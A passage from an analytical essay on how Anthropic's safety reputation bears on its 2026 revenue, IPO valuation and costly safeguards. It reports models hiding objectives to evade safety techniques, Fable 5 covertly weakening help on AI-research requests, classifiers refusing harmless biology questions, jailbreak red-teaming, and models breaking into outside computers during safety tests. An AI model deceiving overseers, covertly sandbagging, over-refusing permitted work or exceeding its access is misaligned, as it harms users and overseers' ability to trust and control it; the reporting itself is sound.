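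Buyers have also paid far more to avoid weaker models. The investor Tunguz (2025) looked at data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they select. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as the leading labs' models, but their share stayed at around 22–25%. The most likely reason is capability, since Menlo Ventures judged open models to be nine to twelve months behind. Menlo also reported that enterprises were reluctant to use the APIs of Chinese companies, which made many of the best open models. Those companies do seem to have lost business because of distrust, though buyers were probably thinking of their own data and legal exposure.

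By 2026, price mattered more to business customers. In June, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported that corporate customers were pushing back against their AI bills, and that Anthropic could suffer more than other labs because it relies so heavily on those customers. In July, *EY Survey* (McWilliams, 2026) reported that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November at a price 20% below that of the version it replaced.

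Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter, after rising about 144% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. One possible explanation is that buyers had found a better model elsewhere. In the week of September 7, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, according to Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showed OpenAI's Astra model overtaking Anthropic's Fable the same month.

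The shift in September came too late to explain most of the slowdown in a quarter that began in July. Ramp's broader index, which counts the businesses that pay each lab, still had Anthropic ahead in August, by 43.8% to 39.8%. Resistance to prices may have contributed to the slowdown, and no company grows by 144% a quarter for long. The September figures do show that developers who could change models easily moved their money to a rival, but I know of no sign in the spending data that the rival's safety record attracted them.

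### The cost of changing suppliers

A dissatisfied customer can punish a supplier without leaving it, by giving its next project to another. Most companies could do this, since 81% of those in the a16z survey were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Anthropic may be especially vulnerable. In an August 2026 survey of 169 organisations with 100 or more employees, Marshall found that 52 of the 75 using OpenAI's platform for building agents made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. The result covers only one month, and the leading platform in this monthly survey changed three times in four waves as the sample changed.

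Moving an existing application to another model often takes weeks of engineering, even though many companies have installed gateways, software that lets an engineer change models by editing one line of code. In an October survey by Marshall of people who work on AI, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% found it almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the company had to rework the application or go back to the original model.

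Changing models is difficult because engineers fit their prompts, tools and tests to how one model behaves. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said that a new model "just maybe acts differently". PayPal now does less fine-tuning (training models further on its own examples), partly because it has to start again with each new model.

The October figures include upgrades between models from the same supplier. Changing supplier is rarer. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, 66% had upgraded with their existing supplier, and 23% had done neither.

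When customers can't easily switch suppliers, a damaged reputation hurts an AI lab less, at least at first. If news broke that a lab had been careless, a bank using its model would probably keep its existing chatbot running and send new work elsewhere, so the lab would lose the business gradually. Slow losses are a weaker deterrent because labs give less weight to losses further in the future. But a buyer who knows that leaving will take weeks has more reason to choose carefully.

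### Was safety Anthropic's decisive advantage?

An article in VentureBeat argues that safety was a selling point for Anthropic's model, Claude. The article's best evidence comes from customers. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs". GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, found that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors".

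Safety evidently mattered to these buyers, but a few satisfied customers can't show why thousands of others signed. Palo Alto Networks, as a cybersecurity company, cares about security more than most, and it also reported developing features 20–30% faster with Claude. The article takes its market-share figures from Menlo, which attributes them to coding.

One argument is that safety training also makes a model more predictable. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles that buyers can read. Before a release, it repeatedly attacks the model and monitors its internal activity for signs of deception or flattery. According to the article, this work also catches erratic behaviour, so each new Claude acts much like the last. By contrast, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. Such a change is a much bigger problem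 for a company with thousands of employees following fixed workflows than for a private user.

Anthropic's customers adopt new versions quickly, as would be expected if upgrading Claude is unusually easy. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of them had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, whereas 46% of OpenAI's customers were using a version of GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had been out for less time, and customers who use a model for coding gain so much from a better one that they might upgrade quickly even if it were difficult. Predictability also has causes unrelated to safety. According to the article, Anthropic designs its releases for backward compatibility, which a lab with no interest in catastrophic risk could do equally well.

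Even if business customers do prefer safer models because they are more predictable, they will pay only for safety work that makes a model more predictable for them. A model that deceives its overseers is unreliable at work as well as potentially dangerous, so research on preventing deception could pay for itself. Safeguards against bioweapons probably could not, because they do little to make a model more predictable for the buyer.

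Losing its reputation for safety could still do Anthropic serious harm. Airline passengers mostly choose by price and schedule because they assume that every airline is safe, and they would drop one that they thought might crash. Safety may work the same way for AI buyers, as a minimum that all the leading labs currently meet. If so, it would rarely show up in surveys about why customers chose a supplier, but falling below the minimum could still be ruinous. Those surveys don't measure what might drive customers away, which is the risk that Anthropic's prospectus warns about.

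### Separating a safety premium from a performance premium

Anthropic built its lead in coding while it was also the lab best known for safety, so researchers can't tell from its sales alone whether customers were paying for its coding ability or its reputation for safety. A study would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

One option is a choice experiment. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of imaginary suppliers whose qualities they had set at random, and ask which one each manager would buy from. Suppose that the appeal of an offer is

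V = a × performance + b × customer safety + c × third-party safety − k × price

and that the chance of a manager picking the first offer over the second is 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)). With enough choices, the researchers can estimate all four weights. The ratio c/k is then the price rise that a buyer would accept for one more point of third-party safety, and b/k is the same for customer safety. To find out whether safety works as a minimum, some of the imaginary suppliers should have failing grades, since a buyer who ignores the difference between good and excellent may still reject bad. The choices would be hypothetical, but a manager weighing several qualities at once has less opportunity to give the respectable answer than one who is asked directly about safety.

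Researchers could use spending data to test whether news about a lab's third-party safety affects how much customers spend on its models. They could pick days when such news came out but the lab's models and prices stayed the same, then compare the change in spending on that lab with the change at its rivals. OpenRouter suits this test because its users can switch models with each request. However, they are mostly developers, and more than half of the usage comes from outside the United States, so they may respond quite differently from a bank. Labs also release models so often that few weeks would be free of other news.

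AI labs could run the cleanest test of whether protecting third parties helps them win business. Anthropic, for example, could brief a randomly chosen half of its prospective customers on safeguards against catastrophic misuse and give the other half an equally long briefing on coding, then compare how many in each group signed and how much they spent. A disappointing result would be awkward for any employees who defend expensive safeguards by arguing that customers want them.

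## How the safety position enters revenue and valuation

No lab is known to have run such a test and published the result, so anyone valuing Anthropic's shares has to guess how much of its revenue depends on its safety position. Investors pay for many years of future sales, so if a company's reputation for safety brings in a few billion dollars a year, it can add far more than that to the company's valuation.

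### Where the money comes from

Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), who reviewed the prospectus in *AI*. The company also gave investors a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of the first-half total. If Anthropic lost its reputation for carefulness, the damage would therefore depend mostly on how business customers reacted.

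A few of those companies account for a large share of Anthropic's revenue. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, notes that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers accounted for about 25%, and none exceeded 10%. If those five contributed equally, losing any two would cut Anthropic's sales by about a tenth.

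About 48% of revenue over the same nine months came through Anthropic's cloud partners, which resell Claude to their own customers. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud already has a contract with Amazon and has probably approved Amazon's security, so the sale rests partly on trust in Amazon. This may protect Anthropic in a small scandal, but less so in a big one, because a cloud company that offers several labs' models can move a worried customer to another lab's model and keep the business. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that these partners are also Anthropic's investors, computing suppliers and competitors.

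If many customers wanted to leave, contracts would do little to slow them. At the end of June, according to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract that it had not yet delivered, less than the $11.6 billion it took in during the second quarter. It has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. Each such deal makes revenue more secure and delays the point at which a disappointed customer can leave.

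Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending nine times as much. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated 140% in June, with an upper bound of 170%. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly fifteen times that of a year earlier, so if the retention and revenue figures cover similar periods, existing customers supplied about three-fifths of sales.

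When a bank that has used Claude for a year decides whether to use more of it, its own experience probably matters more than Anthropic's reputation. The safety position can influence new customers more, because they have less experience to rely on. Spending can also rise without much deliberation. A consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

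Customers also move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models no more than six months old. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) takes this as a sign that new models are the key to growth. Few customers can have a long record with any one model, so they have to test each new version quickly or assume that the company was as careful with it as with the last. A reputation for safety earns money when customers make that assumption. The rapid turnover may also help a lab recover from a failure, since within half a year most of its sales will come from models released after it.

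Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of it came from distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times and trains another model on the answers. If Anthropic caught every violation, its sales would be a little lower, so investors who value the company by its sales are also paying for revenue from customers who break its rules.

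### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

Anthropic's warning about its "safety-focused positioning" applies only "to the extent" that enterprises choose the company for that reason. The warning includes no estimate of that extent, so it would be accurate whether the positioning accounted for half of all sales or almost none.

The number may be missing for reasons other than evasion. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, which is why investors know about the two customers at 12%, but no rule requires it to work out why customers buy. Anthropic may not know, since most customers have several reasons and would struggle to rank them. It could find out more than it has told investors, though, and a company that believed its safety position was a large commercial advantage would have some reason to present evidence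 of that in a document meant to sell shares.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic warns that a safety lapse could have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on it because it serves enterprises. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A person who reads about a chatbot's failure may keep using it, whereas a bank must answer to regulators, a board and its own customers. Large customers also have little to gain by tolerating a supplier that worries them. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, Fried reports, and in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. For such a company, a small chance of being involved in the next scandal could easily outweigh any saving from staying with Anthropic.

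PitchBook estimates that consumers account for 50% to 60% of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI would probably lose less from the same failure, at least in business sales. But the argument applies much better to the safety of customers than to the safety of third parties, because customers have less reason to leave over a lapse that harms only other people.

Nolan counts Amodei's personal reputation among the five risks that stood out, alongside human extinction and the Pentagon dispute. Customers and investors cannot inspect most of what Anthropic does to protect third parties, so they rely partly on their impression of the person who describes it. If Amodei turned out to have exaggerated one claim, people would have reason to doubt the others, including those they could not check. His reputation could also suffer for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a political quarrel, and sales might then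 fall even though the models were no less safe.

Ordinary shareholders who disagreed with the company's approach to safety could do little except sell, because Anthropic has issued a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. This protects Amodei from investors who want him to care less about safety, and would equally protect him from investors who thought he had stopped caring about it.

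Anthropic also warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. In Klein and Leffler's model, the seller always knows whether it is delivering good quality, but an entirely honest lab could lose the ability to tell whether its models are as safe as its reputation suggests. The threat of losing customers would then give the lab a reason to spend more on measurement, but could not make it fix a flaw it had not found.

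### How much of the share price could depend on it

A company's revenue exposure to a belief about it is the part of its sales that it would lose if people stopped holding that belief. Anthropic has published no figure for its exposure to the belief that it is safe, so anyone studying the question can only test several possible figures.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at the same rate. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, about 26 times that annual revenue. If 20% of its sales depend on its reputation for safety, and half of those would disappear if that reputation collapsed, it would lose 10% of its revenue, or $6.7 billion a year. If investors still valued the company at 26 times revenue, its value would fall by about $175 billion.

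| Sales that depend on the safety position | Share of those that leave | Revenue lost per year | Value lost at 26 times revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $0.3 billion | $9 billion |
| 5% | 50% | $1.7 billion | $44 billion |
| 20% | 50% | $6.7 billion | $175 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $16.8 billion | $438 billion |

The percentages are invented, and the surveys of business customers fit the upper rows at least as well as the lower ones. Even so, the sums at stake are large compared with what a lab might save by being careless. If a lab could again save $2 billion by cutting its safety work, its owners would lose on average if the chance of discovery exceeded about 1.1% with $175 billion at stake, or about 23% with $9 billion at stake. For a company this valuable, a modest exposure may therefore be enough to make carelessness unprofitable on average, provided customers would leave over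 a lapse that did them no harm.

A high valuation also makes hiding a safety lapse more valuable. In the $175 billion case, lowering the chance of discovery by ten percentage points would be worth $17.5 billion to shareholders, almost nine times the saving from cutting the safety work. Investors' belief that Anthropic is careful gives the company more reason both to prevent lapses and to hide them.

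### Why slower growth could cost more

It is optimistic to assume that investors would keep paying 26 times revenue after a scandal. They pay that much because they expect revenue to grow enormously, and the scandal could make them doubt that growth as well as current sales.

PitchBook's note shows how much growth they need. It begins from free cash flow, the money left over after a company has paid its running costs, taxes and investments. PitchBook assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. Its published ranges fit a standard formula, in which F is the free cash flow in 2030:

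value today = F × 1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03) / 1.12⁴ ≈ 7.3 × F

The first division turns the cash flows after 2030 into a lump sum, and the second discounts that sum back over four years. Anthropic's private valuation at the time was $965 billion, and F had to be between $120 billion and $135 billion for the company to be worth that much. PitchBook expected a mature Anthropic to keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

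PitchBook started from revenue of $50 billion a year. To reach $400 billion, a round figure within that range, revenue has to grow eightfold in four years, or about 68% a year. If distrust cuts growth to 58% a year, revenue in 2030 is $313 billion, which is 22% lower. At an unchanged profit margin, the company's value also falls by 22%. On a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is about $380 billion, more than twice the loss in the earlier example. This can happen without any customer leaving, if customers expand their use of Claude a little more slowly or choose a rival for their next project.

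Anthropic's computing commitments would make a loss of sales more damaging, because it owes much of the money however little its customers use. According to Kahn, it has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter operating margin as 11% on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, so it earned roughly $1.8 billion on that measure. If costs had stayed the same, losing 10% of sales would have removed almost $1.7 billion, nearly all of that profit. Anthropic could use some of the idle computers for research, but that wouldn't bring in revenue that quarter. In PitchBook's pessimistic case, in which revenue reaches only $150 billion to $200 billion and gross margins fall below 35%, the company is worth 70% to 81% less than $965 billion.

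Many things besides a loss of trust could take ten points off Anthropic's growth. A rival could release a better coding model, or businesses could decide that cheaper models are good enough. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, described the latter risk to Axios as "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic itself expects its growth to slow. Investors looking at one disappointing quarter might therefore never agree on how much a loss of trust had contributed.

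### What investors say they are paying for

Professional investors seldom assess safety as a separate factor. PitchBook scores frontier labs on capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence in computing, governance and the durability of their competitive advantage. None of the five scores measures safety, although Rolfes, who wrote the PitchBook note, also called safety "central to" Anthropic's brand. Anthropic earned 9.0 out of 10 for the durability of its advantage, mainly because businesses have integrated its coding tool, Claude Code, deeply into their systems.

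A reputation for safety could still raise some of these scores indirectly. Trust improves the quality of revenue if it keeps customers loyal, and PitchBook mentions that Claude has become part of customers' "compliance frameworks". But PitchBook also counts Anthropic's public benefit corporation status as a "structural risk". An investor who reasons this way would welcome the sales that safety brings in but rate the company lower for the legal duties that make its promises more credible.

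Other investors make similar arguments. According to Fried, Tunguz told readers that fast growth, high margins and an operating profit supported a very high valuation, while $637 billion of computing commitments and uncertain customer loyalty counted against it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

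The prices investors had paid by June don't show a safety premium either. PitchBook put Anthropic's valuation at 20.5 times its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), compared with 26 to 34 times for OpenAI and 78 times for xAI. Anthropic had the lowest multiple of the three, whereas it should have had the highest if investors paid extra for each dollar of sales at a lab known for safety. This is weak evidence, because small companies often have high multiples and Anthropic's revenue was rising so fast that any valuation soon looked cheap. But it suggests that any safety premium comes from Anthropic selling more rather than from investors paying more for each dollar of sales.

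### What the stock market listing shows

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, for a total of about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day. First-day rises are common because underwriters, the banks that sell new shares, usually set the price low enough to be sure of finding buyers. The rise therefore shows little about what buyers valued in the company.

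The share price has been volatile since then. It fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026), but by December 4 it was about 45% above the offer price (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). The company's total value dropped below $1.5 trillion and then rose to about $2.2 trillion, a swing of more than $650 billion in eleven trading days. That is nearly four times the loss from a collapse of the safety position in the example above.

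Part of the explanation may be that the offering covered only about one share in eighteen, so a fairly small group of eager or frightened traders can move the price of the entire company. The first-day value was also above $1.65 trillion, the top of PitchBook's optimistic range. PitchBook made that estimate in June, before Anthropic's latest growth, but buyers at these prices are still betting on an extraordinary future, and small changes in how likely that future seems change the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

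A share price reflects everything investors believe about a company, so measuring how much a lab's reputation for safety affects it requires a comparison. The obvious comparison is with a lab that has the same models, customers and growth but no such reputation. No such lab exists, and even rough equivalents are hard to find on the stock market. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, xAI is part of SpaceX, and AI models are a small part of what Google's and Meta's shareholders own.

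Researchers could instead compare how Anthropic's shares and other technology shares move when news about Anthropic's safety comes out, much as Karpoff and colleagues did for companies caught in fraud. The method works best with hundreds of companies because unrelated surprises then tend to cancel out, which doesn't happen with one company that has traded for eleven days. A fall in the share price after a real scandal would also reflect the expected costs of lawsuits and regulation, not only the loss of customers' trust.

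Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer another measure. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the disappointing third-quarter figures had lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because everyone already knew that the company's models had been behind its rivals' for a while. Two other markets could measure more directly how much Anthropic's value depends on being seen as safe, one on its worth if it suffered a serious safety failure and one on its worth if it didn't. But traders would have to agree on what counted as a failure, and companies that have failures may differ from the others in many ways.

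### A safety company without customers

Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has the safety position but no sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to build a safe AI far more capable than people, and planned to release nothing before that. PitchBook listed it at $32 billion with no revenue as of June 1, 2026, and gave it 2.3 out of 10, the lowest score of the five companies it rated.

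Safe Superintelligence had no customers, so its investors cannot have been paying for customers' belief that it was careful. They may not have been paying for safety at all. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, is among the best-known researchers in the field and could probably have raised billions for a company without "safe" in its name. The company's valuation therefore reflects both his talent and its safety position, much as Anthropic's reflects both its safety position and its lead in coding.

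In June, investors valued Anthropic thirty times as highly as Safe Superintelligence, so a famous founder and a promise of safety account for only a small part of Anthropic's valuation unless they also help it sell something. If Anthropic lost trust, its customers could cut their spending the same week. Safe Superintelligence has no quarterly sales figure to protect, so a loss of trust would not affect it until a researcher declined a job or it next needed to raise money.

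## Safety measures that cost sales

Anthropic has taken some safety precautions that turned customers away. It warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions could slow its progress relative to competitors, and Morningstar advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would limit how the company makes money from its best models. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic claimed more credit in its August 2026 risk report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company listed the delayed release of its Mythos model and a rule on retaining customer data among the benefits of its position at the frontier.

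### What a costly measure proves

A company that loses money on a safety measure seems to prove that it cares about safety, since a company that didn't care would have kept the money. Economists call this a costly signal. It works only if the cost exceeds what the company gets back. Let C be the profit that a measure costs in lost sales, B its commercial benefit (publicity, trust, protection from rivals), and v the amount the company would pay to prevent the harm for its own sake. A company that cares only about profit adopts the measure if B is greater than C. A company that also cares about the harm adopts it if B + v is greater than C. The measure therefore separates the two only if

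B < C < B + v

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $300 million in lost sales and brings it publicity worth $100 million. Only a company that would pay more than $200 million to prevent the harm would adopt it. If the publicity were worth $400 million, any company would adopt the measure, and the lost sales would not be evidence of its motives. A shortage of computing capacity can have the same effect, because a lab already selling all its capacity can replace a customer it turns away and so lose almost no sales.

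### Turning away Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. Its terms already excluded customers inside China, but their subsidiaries registered elsewhere could still buy. Anthropic argued that an authoritarian government could force these companies to share data or help its intelligence services. The rule is meant to protect people whom that government might harm.

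Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue this way. For scale, $300 million would be about 6.5% of its 2025 revenue. Amodei did not say what period the sum covered, and outsiders can't check how much the excluded firms would have bought. Anthropic has not put a figure on the loss from any of the other measures.

The ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries, so excluding Chinese-owned firms helps protect its lead. The ban was useful politically too. During the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei cited the lost revenue as evidence that it had defended America's lead in AI at its own expense. Anthropic knew it would lose sales when it made the decision but could not be sure of these benefits, which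 makes it more likely that the ban was sincere. It is less clear how much the ban protects anyone, because an excluded company can go to any lab without such a rule or download an open model that is some months behind.

### Holding back Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave it to a limited group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Other customers had to wait for a model of the same class until June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards.

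Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than about six months old, so the two-month delay may have used up a third of the period in which a model sells best. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it lost.

Scarce computing capacity probably made the loss smaller. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity to include it again. The shortage was limited, since customers who paid by usage had full access from the first day. But if capacity was as tight in April, Anthropic could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos. It also earned some money from Mythos in the meantime, charging Glasswing's members more than twice the later price of Fable 5.

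The restriction was also good publicity, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is telling customers how good it is. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes months of teaser headlines about a model with extraordinary capabilities. Glasswing also brought Anthropic closer to the large firms it wants as customers. One of them, the financial technology company FIS, used the programme to test Anthropic's models against its own systems and later endorsed another Anthropic product.

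However, Anthropic used the delay to do the work it had said was necessary, building new safeguards and paying outsiders to attack them. In more than 1,000 hours, the outsiders found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A company that only wanted publicity could have done much less. The decision was probably sincere, but the publicity may have been worth more than the lost sales, in which case a purely commercial company could have made the same decision.

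Withholding a model from customers also costs less if the company can use it itself. Mowshowitz points out that by August Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and meant to keep it for internal use. It may have been too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release. Anthropic's researchers could still use it, an advantage its rivals did not have.

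### Answers from a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Most of the people affected had done nothing wrong. Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, and a classifier caught every dangerous request but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. In a later post about Fable 5, Anthropic said that it deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign, and that it had made this safety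 margin much larger than for any earlier model.

The effect varied widely around the 5% average, depending on the customer's field. In a small test published on the site seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. An accounting firm might never notice the safeguard, whereas a biotechnology company would be paying for a model it could hardly use. Security firms would also have gained little from choosing Fable 5, because Anthropic found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks with the classifiers on.

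Anthropic has since narrowed the biology safeguard. An August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fewer switches need not mean less protection, because a better classifier can let through a question about a blood test and still stop one about a pathogen. But the figure shows only how much less often customers are interrupted, not whether more of the dangerous requests now get through.

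Anthropic also designed Fable 5 to recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and to give less effective help without telling the user, a restriction that was harder to defend. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry that followed. Within days Anthropic apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the reversal on June 11.

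Secretly weakened answers are a problem for customer safety, because a programmer who gets bad code can't tell whether the model failed or Anthropic weakened the answer. The restriction might protect the public by slowing the spread of powerful AI. It would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so a lab with no interest in safety could want it just as much. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

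A critic quoted in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* said Anthropic was betting that people trust its brand enough to put up with refusals. If they do, a company with a reputation for safety loses fewer sales to its safeguards, because customers forgive a careful company for restrictions they would resent from another. That goodwill is limited, though, and it shrinks when safeguards block harmless requests.

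### Keeping customers' data

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring business customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An OpenAI executive gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question may look harmless on its own. An attacker may also reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Monitoring over time can also protect customers by helping to reveal when someone is using their stolen credentials.

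According to Anthropic, the rule changed nothing for most customers. It affected those with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI company stores none of their prompts or answers. Many of these customers were in regulated industries. A bank that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts, and a law firm must control who sees privileged material. Stored data can also end up in court. In a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data.

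Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* called the rule a huge adjustment for enterprises. The day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. Many businesses declined to use the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, also declined because it did not want to expose its private test questions.

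In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that requiring data logs would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI did not follow. On August 19, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention, and previewed a way to look for patterns of misuse without its staff reading customers' data. It also said that some recent models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that many organisations could not accept this. News of a new Anthropic design broke the next day, and Anthropic described it in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

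| | Anthropic, June rule | Anthropic, new design | OpenAI's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Anthropic | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI with keys that only the customer has |
| Who can read flagged conversations | Reviewers approved by Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who responds to a warning | Anthropic | The customer's staff | OpenAI, knowing only the type and severity of the activity |

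Anthropic's new design should work well against a thief with stolen credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the customer. OpenAI's design handles that case better, at least as described. DeepLearning.AI objected in an article that neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read data the company says it can't see.

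OpenAI's announcement probably didn't cause Anthropic's redesign. Reuters reported that Anthropic had been working on it for months with more than 100 customers. Competition may better explain Anthropic's interim offer. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic therefore gave up monitoring them over time before it had a replacement, though its classifiers still checked their requests as they arrived.

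*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the customer-held option was available by November 23. For everyone else, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days of retention as the default, so an unknown buyer gets more scrutiny than a large bank. This divides the risk sensibly, provided the bank's credentials stay secure.

Nobody has published the cost of the rule. Mowshowitz lists the rule among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Lost sales equal to even 1% of that quarter's revenue would be $168 million.

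Of the four measures, the retention rule is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for the safety of third parties. The rule freed no computing capacity and brought little favourable publicity, and the company expected customers to dislike it. It was also a poor example of the race to the top, because OpenAI used its lack of such a rule as a selling point. If OpenAI had adopted the same rule, customers would have had less reason to leave Anthropic over it.

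Rivals sometimes take safety precautions that Anthropic doesn't. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on training new models that same week because of safety concerns, while Anthropic saw no need to do so. But a pause in training doesn't require customers' agreement or put their data at risk, so a lab probably won't lose sales over one until its next model is late.

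## What a safety failure costs a company known for safety

Customers who chose a lab because it seemed careful have more reason to leave after a careless mistake than customers who never considered safety. Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that a safety lapse could hurt the company disproportionately. This prediction got an approximate test between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests.

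### Break-ins during safety tests

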